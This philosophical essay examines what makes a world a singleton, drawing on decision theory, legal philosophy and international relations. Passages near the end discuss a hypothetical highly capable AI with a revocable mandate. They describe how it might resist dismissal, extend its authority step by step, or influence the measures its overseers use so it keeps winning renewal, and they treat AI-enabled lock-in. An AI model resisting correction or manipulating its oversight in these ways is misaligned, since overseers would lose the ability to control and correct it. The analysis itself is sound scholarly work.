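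In Sugden's more cautious version, a team reasoner will do her part only if she has some assurance that the others reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force once enough states have ratified it. The assurance might come from a public promise or from long experience of the others' behaviour. Cultures that had developed separately and only recently met would have neither, however similar their values.

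Team reasoning also requires a single best combination. The five settlements have two equally good ones, sending all parts to the first site or sending them all to the second. Gold and Sugden leave open what a team should do when there is a tie like this. Such a team needs another way to choose, such as a custom or a leader.

### The same goals with different information

Shared goals do not even guarantee peace. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) observe in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, "everyone wants peace and prosperity," but people have very different views about how to achieve them. Suppose that two cultures care equally about everyone on Earth. Astronomers in the first have seen a comet on a collision course with Earth, so the first culture prepares to launch a rocket to deflect it. Engineers in the second have found a fault that would make the rocket explode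 over a city. If neither culture knows what the other knows, the first will try to launch the rocket and the second will try to stop the launch, perhaps by force, and both will fight harder the more they care about human life.

Talking would probably end this quarrel, because each culture has evidence that the other lacks. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their later estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. But cultures that came to the same values separately may well have started with different probabilities, and then they could share all their evidence and still disagree about whether to launch.

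### Unity without shared goals

If shared goals were necessary for a singleton, Bostrom's world republic, whose citizens have disparate goals, would not be one. In the mailing-list message *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition, but that a singleton did not imply "a unity of mind" and had more to do with global efficiency. It could contain many independent minds and adopt any of a large number of global goals. One of his examples was letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion. A world government could have that goal even if most of its citizens cared only about their own affairs.

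A republic's parties and provinces disagree about aims just as its citizens do, so the test has the same problem even if, as a defender could argue, it applies only to the world's powerful actors. The republic needs a set of aims at the top that is coherent enough to act on.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under four conditions, the group's utility for such a set of aims must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The conditions are that every member ranks uncertain options by expected utility (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up), that the group does too, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Slightly stronger conditions rule out negative weights, so that the group never counts a member's gain as a loss.

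In an example from Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The last two columns of the table show how the robot values each option, first if it gives its owners equal weight and then if it gives Alice three-quarters of the weight.

| | Alice | Bob | Equal weights | Alice ¾, Bob ¼ |
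|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |

With equal weights the robot halves the cake, as it would for any weight on Alice between one-third and two-thirds. Above two-thirds, it gives her the whole cake. If it tossed a coin for the whole cake to be fair, Alice and Bob would each get an expected value of 15, which is worse for both than half the cake. Harsanyi's result does not determine the weights, so Alice and Bob would have to bargain over them. It also does not show that an actual parliament will be this consistent.

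Alice and Bob each want cake for themselves, so they share no final goal, but the robot that serves them both has a single coherent one. The weighted sum can't save the test by serving as Alice and Bob's shared goal, because neither of them wants to maximize it. Only the robot has that goal, and saying that a single agency must have a goal of its own just repeats part of the definition of an agent.

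### When the parties also hold different beliefs

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and Andrew Critch studied what happens when they don't. Critch was thinking of two states that might build one extremely powerful AI system together instead of racing to build two. The problem would be much the same for two AIs that merged.

Suppose the robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither is persuaded. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice and Bob would each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement to half a cake, which is worth 20 to each.

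No robot with fixed weights can carry out this plan. If the weight on Alice is less than one-third, Bob gets the cake whatever its colour. Between one-third and two-thirds the robot always halves it, and above two-thirds Alice always gets it. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, halving the cake ties with giving it all to one owner, and however the robot breaks the tie, the other owner can expect no more than 20.

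Critch proved that to avoid leaving both parties worse off than they need be, the robot must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. Critch compares this to settling a bet. Over time, the robot gives more and more priority to the wishes of whoever predicts its observations better, even though predicting well doesn't make anyone more deserving.

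The robot is still one decision-maker with one plan. Critch shows that it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that believes that either Alice is right about the world and her aims are correct, or Bob is right about the world and his aims are correct. He calls this link between facts and values a fiction, but it is consistent. So a single agency does not need a fixed ranking of its members' interests, let alone shared interests.

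Gilboa and his co-authors would question whether the robot should accept the bet. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Fighting is worthwhile only to someone who thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, so both can want to fight only if at least one of them is badly wrong. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from fighting, which is more than the 0 from calling it off. Mongin (2005), in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle*, calls such agreement spurious because the reasons behind it conflict, and argues that it gives an outside judge no reason to go along with it.

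Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to share its members' indifference only when the members also agree on the probabilities involved. They proved that society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its beliefs are a weighted sum of individual beliefs. With equal weights, such a society would give each duellist a 50 per cent chance of winning and value the duel at −2, so it would prefer to call the duel off. A robot built this way would think red and green equally likely, and it would halve the cake even though both its owners would rather bet.

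Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that if the members of a group have different beliefs, a group with ordinary beliefs and utilities of its own cannot always follow their unanimous preferences unless one member dictates. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this difficulty to more general kinds of preference. Critch's robot avoids it by giving up the usual separation between beliefs and aims, and a robot with averaged beliefs avoids it by sometimes overruling a preference that every member shares. Either robot could be the single agency at the top of a world where people disagree about a great deal.

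Critch's result assumes that the parties have already learned all they can from each other, and it doesn't protect against a party who lies about its beliefs to get a better deal. A robot that ignored Bob completely would also satisfy Critch's condition, since nobody could help Bob without taking something from Alice. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would much rather have half of it than keep to the agreement.

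### Shared goals with good communication

The best reply for a defender of the shared-goals test is to drop the claim that shared goals are necessary and maintain only that they are sufficient when the actors can communicate well. If any one of the five settlements sends a message naming a site, the telescope gets built. The others have every reason to believe the message, because nobody gains by lying to someone who wants the same thing. They also have every reason to comply, so they need no police. Shulman similarly expects that members of his superorganisms could solve collective action problems without any law above them.

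In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", and that sharing values may not help very much. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation, which suggested to him that uniformity is hard to maintain on a large scale. He thought that emulations could get most of the same benefits from property, contracts and trade.

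Hanson's examples do not settle the question, because no family or nation has been able to save a copy of a loyal member and restore it every evening. But if the copies in Shulman's case coordinate well, their shared values may be only part of the reason. Copies restored from one saved state also share beliefs, memories and habits of thought, and regular replacement keeps all of these from drifting apart.

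Some of the communication pools evidence, as the two cultures with the comet and the faulty rocket needed to do. The rest determines what to do when the evidence doesn't settle the choice. If two settlements announce different sites at the same moment, more talk will not help unless it produces a rule, such as letting the oldest settlement's choice stand. People with common goals would gladly accept almost any such rule, since they care far more about choosing the same site than about which site it is. But once they have accepted the rule, they have a procedure for making decisions as a group.

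The procedure matters more to their unity than the goals do. If the settlements kept it but came to want different things, they could still be one agency, much as a republic is, as long as something made the losers go along with the result. If they kept their goals but had no procedure or custom, they would be back to a 1 in 16 chance. A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar point about superorganisms. If emulations put the orders of a particular command hierarchy above their own lives, it doesn't matter whether they agree about anything else.

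Bostrom's converged cultures would need simpler procedures for making joint decisions than a republic does. A shared custom might be enough, and it might have to be if they lived so far apart that messages took years to arrive. Shared goals give each culture a reason to comply, but only while the goals remain shared. A culture whose values had begun to change could follow the rule while it liked the results and then send its part to the other site.

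## Enforcement as the mark of unity

The five settlements could agree to let the oldest settlement's choice of site stand, but the agreement would last only while they were all willing to keep it. To pass the enforcement test, a world needs a body or mechanism that can make its decisions hold even against someone who is no longer willing to accept them.

A world body's decisions could hold even if people sometimes got away with breaking them, as long as nobody could defy it openly and indefinitely. Similarly, an unsolved burglary does not mean that a state has lost control of the country, because the burglar cannot repeal the law or stop the police from applying it to other people.

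The test gives a simple reason for calling the present world multipolar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that Hobbes thought leagues between states were lawful and useful while they lasted, but the members of such a league have no human power above them "to keep them all in awe". A strong member that dislikes the league's decisions can ignore them.

### Supreme commanders and supreme rules

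The test comes from the theory of sovereignty, which is about who holds final authority in a political community. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits, as a householder may when fighting off an intruder. A single agency for the world could therefore leave national armies in place, provided they fought only with its permission.

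Weber's definition includes legitimacy, but the enforcement test does not. Bostrom's world dictatorship would clearly be a singleton even if everyone thought it illegitimate, though the dictator would then have to rely more on threats.

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the legal philosopher John Austin described law in the strict sense as law that political superiors set for political inferiors. At the top is the sovereign, a person or body that most of the society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. If everyone obeyed a world president who always obeyed a certain general, the general would be sovereign. A world that followed a moral code without any commander would have no sovereign, so on Austin's theory it would have no law in the strict sense, and presumably no single agency.

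H. L. A. Hart made the classic objection to Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, he imagines an absolute monarch, Rex, whose people have long obeyed him. Rex dies, and his son Rex II issues a first order. Nobody yet has a habit of obeying Rex II, so on Austin's theory he is not sovereign and his order is not law. Every monarch's death would leave a gap until a new habit formed. Real kingdoms avoid the gap because people accept a rule of succession, such as that the eldest son inherits. A world dictatorship that rested on habit alone would stop being a single agency whenever a dictator died.

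Hart distinguishes a rule from a shared habit. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturdays, nobody blames those who stay at home. Chess players, in contrast, treat the way the queen moves as a standard for everyone who plays, and they object when an opponent ignores it. Cultures that merely happened to behave alike would share a habit, and they might see nothing wrong with another culture giving it up.

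Hart also denied that whoever is supreme must be free of legal limits. Suppose Rex's people accept a rule that any law allowing imprisonment without trial is void. If Rex issues such a law, the courts ignore it. He has failed to make a law, as someone who forgets to have a will witnessed fails to make a will, but he has not disobeyed anyone. He is still the highest legislator, because his valid laws can repeal anyone else's. So a constitution could restrict a world legislature even if no other body were above it.

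Austin could reply that the legislature is not the real sovereign. He held that in Britain sovereignty lay with the king, the peers and the people who elected the House of Commons, and that in the United States it lay with the citizens who appoint the state legislatures, taken as one body. But millions of voters can act as one body only under rules about who may vote and how votes are counted, so even this sovereign depends on rules that it did not create by issuing commands.

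In a later chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart traces the authority of a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order allowed it, the order because a statute allowed it, and the statute because of the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart calls this last rule a rule of recognition. No further rule makes it valid, and it exists because courts and officials use it to identify the law. A country can have such a rule without an unlimited legislator. Under the United States Constitution, for example, no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

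A world with no single ruler might therefore still have a single legal order. *International Law*, a blog post about Hart on EJIL: Talk!, describes one way this could work. Suppose states came to accept that any treaty ratified by two-thirds of them bound them all. The world would then have legislation without a standing legislature or a division between rulers and ruled. The states would have the common procedure that Bostrom's converged cultures lack. To pass the enforcement test, they would also need some way to make the outvoted third comply.

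Hart thought that the international law of his time was only a set of separate rules, since states accepted no rule of recognition that united them. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought it was already a single order, united by a basic norm that makes the customs of states a source of law. EJIL: Talk! adds that lawyers now recognise "peremptory norms", which prevail over any conflicting custom and might serve as the supreme standard of such an order. Who is right matters little for defining a singleton. Bostrom calls the world they describe multipolar, so if Kelsen is right, a world can have a single legal system without being a singleton.

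A single agency can also control separate legal systems. Hart imagines that Rex habitually obeys Tyrannus, the king of a neighbouring country, and says that this would not make Rex's laws part of Tyrannus's legal system. That seems right about the law, but if Rex has to do whatever Tyrannus wants on every important matter, the two kingdoms have only one decision-maker.

### Wendt's world state

Wendt, in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), builds on Weber's definition but thinks a state needs more than force. It also needs legitimacy, so an armed gang would not qualify, though a charismatic dictatorship might. It needs sovereignty, which Wendt defines as the exclusive right to enforce the law, and its members must be able to act consistently as one agent. He thinks that self-interest and coercion help them do so, but that stable unity also requires a shared belief that they are a "We".

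Wendt thinks three things would have to change for the world to become a state in this sense. Members of the world system would have to stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats. If one did attack another, the rest would have to treat the attack as a threat to them all. They would also need a procedure for making binding and legitimate decisions about how to use their combined force. States would give up their sovereignty over security, and cooperation would be compulsory.

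The compulsion separates Wendt's world state from the "pacific federation" that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, which would have had no state-like power. A closer precedent is the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 plan for a permanent alliance of European princes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a congress would settle the members' disputes, and if a member disregarded its decisions, all the others would take up arms against that member at their common expense.

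Wendt says a world state could use national armies for enforcement, perhaps along the lines of NATO, and would not need a single UN army, so long as some structure could "command and enforce a collective response to threats". It would not need a single leader with the final say either, because broad public deliberation could produce binding decisions. Countries could keep control of their own culture, economy and local politics. Wendt thinks the European Union was already close to meeting his requirements within its region, and that a completed, worldwide version of it would be a world state.

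He is probably right that a world state could do without its own army, but it would depend heavily on the loyalty of national armies. Suppose ten countries have equal armies and the world body orders nine of them to stop the tenth. If all nine obey, they should win easily. If five of them side with the tenth, the world body has four armies against six. Each country's decision will depend partly on what it expects the others to do.

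A world army would have a similar problem inside it. In a draft of the article, Wendt (2003) asks what would protect soldiers and police from each other, since all of them are armed and no higher power can restrain them. Hobbes could not answer that the sovereign's authority restrains them, because in his theory that authority depends on a monopoly of force, which the sovereign has only if the soldiers and police already obey. Wendt's solution is the shared identity. The alternative is to give each soldier and police officer a reason to enforce the rules that does not depend on how they see themselves.

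### Rules that enforce themselves

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would work this way, since anyone who breaks it loses the better treatment that its followers give one another. Simple arithmetic shows when that penalty is large enough to deter violations.

Suppose a woman can gain 10 by breaking the code but will lose 30 if the others find out. If the chance of detection is one in two, her expected loss is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is more than she would gain, so she does better to keep the code. If the chance is only one in four, her expected loss is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so she does better to break it. In general, an offence is not worth committing when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain.

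This also explains why the code needs a certain number of followers before self-interest will spread it. Suppose an offender would gain 10 but, if detected, would lose better treatment worth 1 from each follower. With ten followers and a 50% chance of detection, her expected loss is 5. With more than 20 followers, it is more than 10, so anyone facing the same temptation does better to comply, and each new follower raises the penalty further. But detection may become harder as strangers replace neighbours. If the chance of detection fell to 10%, it would take more than 100 followers to deter the same offence.

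The enforcement test requires decisions to hold against anyone, but some offenders have more to gain or less to lose than others. An expected loss of 15 will not deter someone who stands to gain 20. A rich continent that produced everything it needed might lose only 5 if every follower shunned it, so shunning would do little to deter it from breaking the code. The code is therefore weakest against large, self-sufficient powers, which are the actors most likely to make a world multipolar.

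The arithmetic also assumes that the other followers will impose the penalty. Suppose each of them loses 2 by punishing an offender, because they have to give up profitable deals with her. If those who keep dealing with her go unpunished, each follower will do better to keep the 2 and leave the punishment to the rest. If they all do this, the penalty falls from 30 to 0, and even certain detection will not deter anyone.

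Bostrom's code requires followers to favour one another, so a follower who treats a known offender no worse than anyone else also breaks the code and can suffer the same penalty. With an even chance of detection, he would risk an expected loss of 15 to save 2. The people who ought to punish him have the same reason to do so, as do the people who ought to punish them, so no higher authority is needed. But each of them punishes only because he expects the others to. If they all came to believe that nobody would punish offenders, the code could collapse without any change in their values.

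Hart describes societies that work roughly like this in another chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. They have no legislature, courts or officials, only shared rules and general pressure to follow them. Hart thought that people who reject the rules must be a minority, or they would have too little pressure to fear. He also thought that only a small community with close ties of kinship and belief and a stable environment could live successfully in this way. World society is nothing like that, though better technology might partly make up for the difference. Bostrom mentions improved surveillance and reliable lie detection among the things that could help a singleton to form.

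Surveillance would still leave no one with authority to settle whether a person has broken a rule, a defect that Hart considered especially serious. Suppose that half the world's countries accuse the other half of breaking the moral code in a dispute over an island, and are accused of the same in return. Each side withdraws its favour from the other, as the code requires, and punishes any of its own members that keep trading with the enemy. Everyone is enforcing the same code, but the world has split into two hostile blocs. A court that both sides accepted could prevent this, but then they would be relying on an institution as well as a code.

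Bostrom requires the code to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour as well as to be enforced. A code might come close if it made every country spend a fixed share of its income on protecting the Earth from asteroids. But someone would still have to choose between building telescopes and building rockets, and no list of duties written in advance could settle every such choice. To keep meeting Bostrom's condition as circumstances changed, a code would need a way of making new decisions, whether or not counting a shared code makes the concept of a singleton trivial.

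### A mechanism that decides nothing

Enforcement can exist without any way of making new decisions. In one hypothetical case, a network of satellites automatically destroys any rocket carrying a nuclear warhead. The engineers who built it died long ago, and nobody can reprogram it, switch it off or shoot it down, so its one rule binds everyone. Otherwise the world is much as it is today, with about two hundred states that set their own taxes, make their own alliances and sometimes fight with conventional weapons.

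This world is not a singleton in any useful sense. The states still make the decisions, and they plan around the satellites as a fixed obstacle. If astronomers discovered a comet that only a nuclear explosion could deflect, everyone on Earth might agree to make an exception, but the satellites would still destroy the rocket carrying the bomb.

Hart imagines an extreme version of his society without officials, in which nobody can deliberately change a rule or release anyone from a duty, even when the person who benefits from it wants to. He doubts that any real community has ever been quite so rigid. The usual remedy is what he calls a rule of change, which gives some person or body the power to introduce new rules and abolish old ones. The world with the satellites has no such rule for nuclear weapons.

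Someone might object that the satellites are still carrying out the engineers' decision, just as courts apply laws made by people who died long ago. On one version of the theory of sovereignty, old laws remain in force because the present sovereign could repeal them and chooses not to. Hart argued instead that they remain in force because of rules that courts accept now. Neither explanation works for the satellites, because nobody can repeal their rule and it would hold even if nobody accepted it.

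An unbeatable enforcer is not sufficient for a singleton, even if we treat the satellites themselves as the decision-maker. They detect whether a rocket carries a warhead and act accordingly, which would make them an agent in the thin sense that a thermostat is one. But a decision-making agency for the world needs positions on the major issues, and the satellites have a position on only one question.

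### A power that is seldom used

A superintelligent machine might behave exactly like the satellites for centuries and still be a singleton. Bostrom's barely noticeable machine, for example, might do nothing except stop nuclear rockets. Unlike the satellites, it could take on other tasks, and it would let a rocket through to deflect a comet. The enforcement test is about what an agency can do, so the machine passes even if it rarely acts.

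A machine that ruled the world in complete secrecy would not be a sovereign in Austin's sense, because people cannot be in the habit of obeying a ruler they have never heard of. It would not be a world state in Wendt's sense either, because he requires people to regard the existence and operation of the common power as right. Bostrom's concept is broader than theirs, so an enforcement test that fits it must not require either obedience or legitimacy.

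A secret enforcer also could not rely on deterrence, because the moral code's penalties deter only people who expect them. It would have to prevent offences directly, for example by making missiles fail at launch. But Bostrom's machine need not be secret, since people could know that it existed and still not notice it from day to day. Its reputation might then deter most offences, and the rarity of its interventions would be a sign of how secure it was.

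A useful test of which agency is at the highest level is who would get their way in a conflict, given what each side is both able and willing to do. The power to enforce a decision is not enough if the agency would never use it. In many democracies the army could easily overpower the elected government, but the generals are not at the highest level if they would go home when the government dismissed them. The machine is at the highest level by this test, because anyone who tried to fire a nuclear missile against its wishes would fail.

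On this reading, a world republic that has no police because its citizens always accept the result of a vote can also pass the test. Its decisions hold against everyone, given the citizens it actually has. But it would lose its unity if a large group stopped accepting the results, while a republic that could reliably compel them might not.

### An authority that others can end

An agency does not have to enforce its will on every issue to be the highest one. Wendt's world state controls only organised violence, and Bostrom's machine might have only a few tasks. But a body that could enforce decisions only about postal codes on everyone on Earth would not make the world a singleton, because the issue is clearly too minor. Control of force is much more likely to be enough, because whoever has it can often prevail in other disputes too.

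Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes an arrangement that helps show how much an agency must control. In it, an artificial system far more capable than any human institution has authority over one specified area, while national, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost does not propose building such a system, and distinguishes the arrangement from a world government.

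Whether a system with a limited mandate could be a singleton depends first on the area it covers. Rost's examples are checking compliance with treaties, monitoring risks to human existence and resolving coordination failures. A system that only checked or monitored might have no power beyond reporting what it found, in which case it would enforce nothing. One that resolved coordination failures could become involved in almost anything, since weapons, fisheries and taxes can all give rise to them. Who decided what the mandate covered would then matter a great deal. A system that could settle disputes about its own limits could extend them, while one that accepted the rulings of an independent court would be under the court's authority on that question.

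If the mandate is wide and the so-called lower tiers really can withdraw it, then those tiers are at the highest level, because they can overrule the system and it cannot overrule them. The system would be like a government that a parliament can dismiss. It might make nearly all the important decisions, but only as long as the lower tiers allowed it to.

That still leaves open whether there is one agency at the highest level or many. If each of 200 states can withdraw from the system on its own, there are 200 independent decision-makers at the top, and the system is a service they subscribe to. If renewal needs a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, any 134 states can keep the system and any 67 can end it, but no state can leave alone. The states are then deciding as one body, provided that something enforces the result on those that lost the vote. The system could enforce a vote to continue,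 but a vote to end it would need either another enforcer or the system's cooperation.

A body that could only vote yes or no every ten years would not be much of an agency by itself, because it would have no position on matters such as weapons or fisheries. The system would have such positions but could lose its power at the next vote. The single agency, if there is one, is probably the whole arrangement, just as a democratic state includes both its voters and its government. Austin would have looked for the sovereign among the voters, but Hart's account fits this case better because the voters and the system each get their powers from a rule that both accept.

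All of this assumes that the lower tiers could enforce a withdrawal. Rost points out that a formal power to override the system is of little use if people lack the practical capacity to exercise it, and that this system is by definition much more capable than they are. The system might value accepting correction, or conclude that keeping people's trust was worth the risk of dismissal. Perhaps its designers could make resistance impossible, though Rost notes that nobody has shown how to do this for a system so capable. The human institutions are at the highest level if the system would step down when told to, even if it could resist. But if it would resist successfully, it is already at the highest level, regardless of how people vote.

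Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which Rost also discusses, makes the capacity to resist important in itself, because it holds that people are unfree if anyone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it is never used. By this standard, people might be unfree even under a system that would always step down. That is a reason to worry about the arrangement, but it does not change whether the people or the system would prevail in a disagreement.

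Rost compares the system to the dictators of the Roman Republic, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. A dictator had full authority but was supposed to preserve the constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the institution worked partly because dictators were not vastly more capable than other Romans, who expected them to give up power and could punish them if they refused. A far more capable machine might have no such reasons to resign.

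The lower tiers could also lose control gradually, without any confrontation. Legislatures pleased with the system's work might delegate more to it, and a crisis might push it to exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Since problems in one area affect others, the case for extending its authority would often be plausible. Each step could be lawful and even sensible. People would need to judge whether the system deserved renewal, and Rost warns that it could anticipate and influence the measures they used. It might then win every renewal vote without disobeying an order.

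## The absence of effective rivals as the mark of unity

If people could neither dismiss a system like Rost's nor win any other conflict with it, it would have no effective rivals, and the world would pass the no-rivals test. This test often gives the same answer as the enforcement test, but it is easier to apply to a world at peace because an observer can compare armies and arsenals without waiting for somebody to disobey.

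This idea underlies Bostrom's remark that a singleton could prevent any threat to its supremacy, and his later description of a singleton as internally coordinated and without external opponents. The later description belongs to a thought experiment about a "wise singleton", which is also patient and careful about risks to its own existence. The question is how capable it would have to be to take over much of the accessible universe. *Superintelligence 8* reports that the threshold appears to be low, and that human intelligence is already enough.

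Humanity as a whole passes the no-rivals test today, although the present world is multipolar. It has no known opponents, since no other species can threaten it and nobody has found any aliens. It falls short of being a singleton mainly because it lacks internal coordination, which the test does not require.

A defender can avoid this result by applying the test to a particular decision-maker, such as one government, and treating everyone else as a possible rival. But then we need another way to tell whether the leader is one decision-maker. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post from the same reading group, gives an example of a leader that may not be one. Copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, but if different parties controlled different copies, the program would not be a "strategic unit" and might dominate nobody.

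### Three kinds of supremacy

Bostrom calls an overwhelming lead a decisive strategic advantage, which KatjaGrace summarises as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts depends on the actor's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction. A state could have enough bombs to ruin every other country without being able to rule any of them.

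*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) gives a more specific definition, under which an actor has the advantage if it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. A chess player who is a queen ahead does not have the advantage if the other player can still force a draw.

The advantage therefore depends on what opponents can do, and size is only a rough guide to that. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The commenter diegocaleiro objected that the project would not need to dominate the whole economy, because matching the northern hemisphere's armies might be enough. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the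 project only a modest share of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage has not yet removed anyone. Until it acts, other governments go on making their own decisions.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes a more settled kind of supremacy. It examines whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person) could keep an institution in power for millions of years. A "dominant institution" has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI agents, and tries to keep its coercive power for as long as possible. An actor that did not mind losing its lead would therefore not qualify.

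To stay dominant, the institution might have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That comes to nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched, but they expected computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer. They also thought far less surveillance would probably be enough. Their main doubt was about cybersecurity, because with power so centralised, a hack might cause worldwide damage.

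People under a dominant institution could still run many of their own affairs, and might even be able to change the system by voting. But they could not set up a power independent of the institution, so there would be no other agency at the highest level. The paper calls such an institution "singleton-like".

Unipolarity, a term from the study of international relations, leaves other states much more independence than a singleton would. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, defines a unipolar world as a system of separate states with only one great power and no authority above the states. The great power has no competitor, but other states can still act independently, especially on issues they care about more than it does. If it could control the external behaviour of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy. A hegemon would be much closer to a singleton, though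 the states under it might still govern themselves at home.

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was the United States failing to stay involved abroad. Monteiro replied that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. His count is also evidence that a unipolar world is not a singleton, because the United States fought those wars against other states, while a world government fighting the same campaigns would have been putting down rebellions.

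Scholars separately dispute whether the United States is still the only great power. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth placed it safely above China, and a reply from the Cato Institute called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". On either view, the world has many independent agencies at the highest level.

### Defeating, deterring and blocking

A state can be an effective rival without being able to defeat the leader. Suppose the leading state has ten times the conventional forces of a smaller one, but the smaller state has ten submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The smaller state would lose a conventional war, but if even one submarine survived the leader's attack, that submarine could destroy several of the leader's cities.

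The leader would need to be extraordinarily good at finding submarines to remove this risk. If it had a 90 per cent chance of sinking each one, and the chances were independent, its chance of sinking all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one survived, and few governments would run that risk to gain a province.

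Monteiro described the American military as ten times more powerful than any other, but he still counted eight nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, as "major powers" that could deter any other state. To qualify, a state needs only a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war.

Deterrence protects some decisions better than others. If the leader ordered the smaller state to dissolve its government, the smaller state could refuse, and its threat to retaliate against an invasion would be believable. A threat to start a nuclear war would not be believable if the leader took over a fishing ground on the other side of the world. So the smaller state controls its domestic affairs but has little influence elsewhere. It can also block any policy that needs everyone to take part. A worldwide ban on engineered viruses, for example, would be incomplete as long as this state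 kept its laboratories open.

That is enough to make the world multipolar, since the leader cannot overrule the smaller state on matters as important as its weapons and its form of government. The leader also lacks a decisive strategic advantage, at least in Takahashi's sense, because it has no reliable countermeasure to the surviving submarines.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how an actor might gain such an advantage, explains that the leader would have to overcome the smaller state's willingness to retaliate, its ability to do so, or the power of the retaliation to hurt. The leader might kill everyone who could give the order, find every submarine, or build shelters and missile defences. It might also have a ruler who did not care how many citizens died. The same ten submarines that deterred one government could therefore fail to deter its successor,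 so an election or a coup in one country can end another state's status as a rival.

An actor may also be able to block the leader without being able to deter it. Suppose a small, unarmed country has the only mine for a metal that satellites need. It could halt the leader's satellite programme by closing the mine. But the leader could quickly seize the mine, so the country gets its way only until the leader cares enough to send troops. This is like the freedom that weak states have in Monteiro's unipolar world, and it does not put the country at the highest level.

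Even unlimited force cannot remove every obstacle to a ruler's plans. If a dictator wants all his subjects to love him sincerely, any one of them can thwart him. Taken literally, Bostrom's proviso that nothing could "thwart its plans" would mean that this dictator did not head a singleton, however completely he ruled. The test has to be limited to important matters, such as who controls weapons and territory, and some vagueness about which other matters count is inevitable.

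A constitutional court can also block a world government on important matters, but like the courts in Hart's example of Rex, it is not a rival as long as both sides accept the rule that gives it its power. It would become a rival if it raised an army and began issuing its own laws. So to count a leader's rivals, we already need to know who belongs to the leader.

### A world where nobody rules

Suppose a thousand villages of about a hundred people each are scattered across a continent. Traders pass between them, but no village can spare enough food or people to send a war party even to its nearest neighbour. Each village decides everything for itself. None can defeat, deter or block any other, so no village has an effective rival.

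This world of a thousand villages is not a singleton, because the villages decide independently and no authority stands above them. No village has a rival for supremacy, since none is supreme, so the absence of rivals is not sufficient for a singleton. Nor can we treat each village as a singleton in its own world, as Bostrom does with civilisations too far apart to affect one another, because the villagers trade, catch each other's diseases and draw water from the same river.

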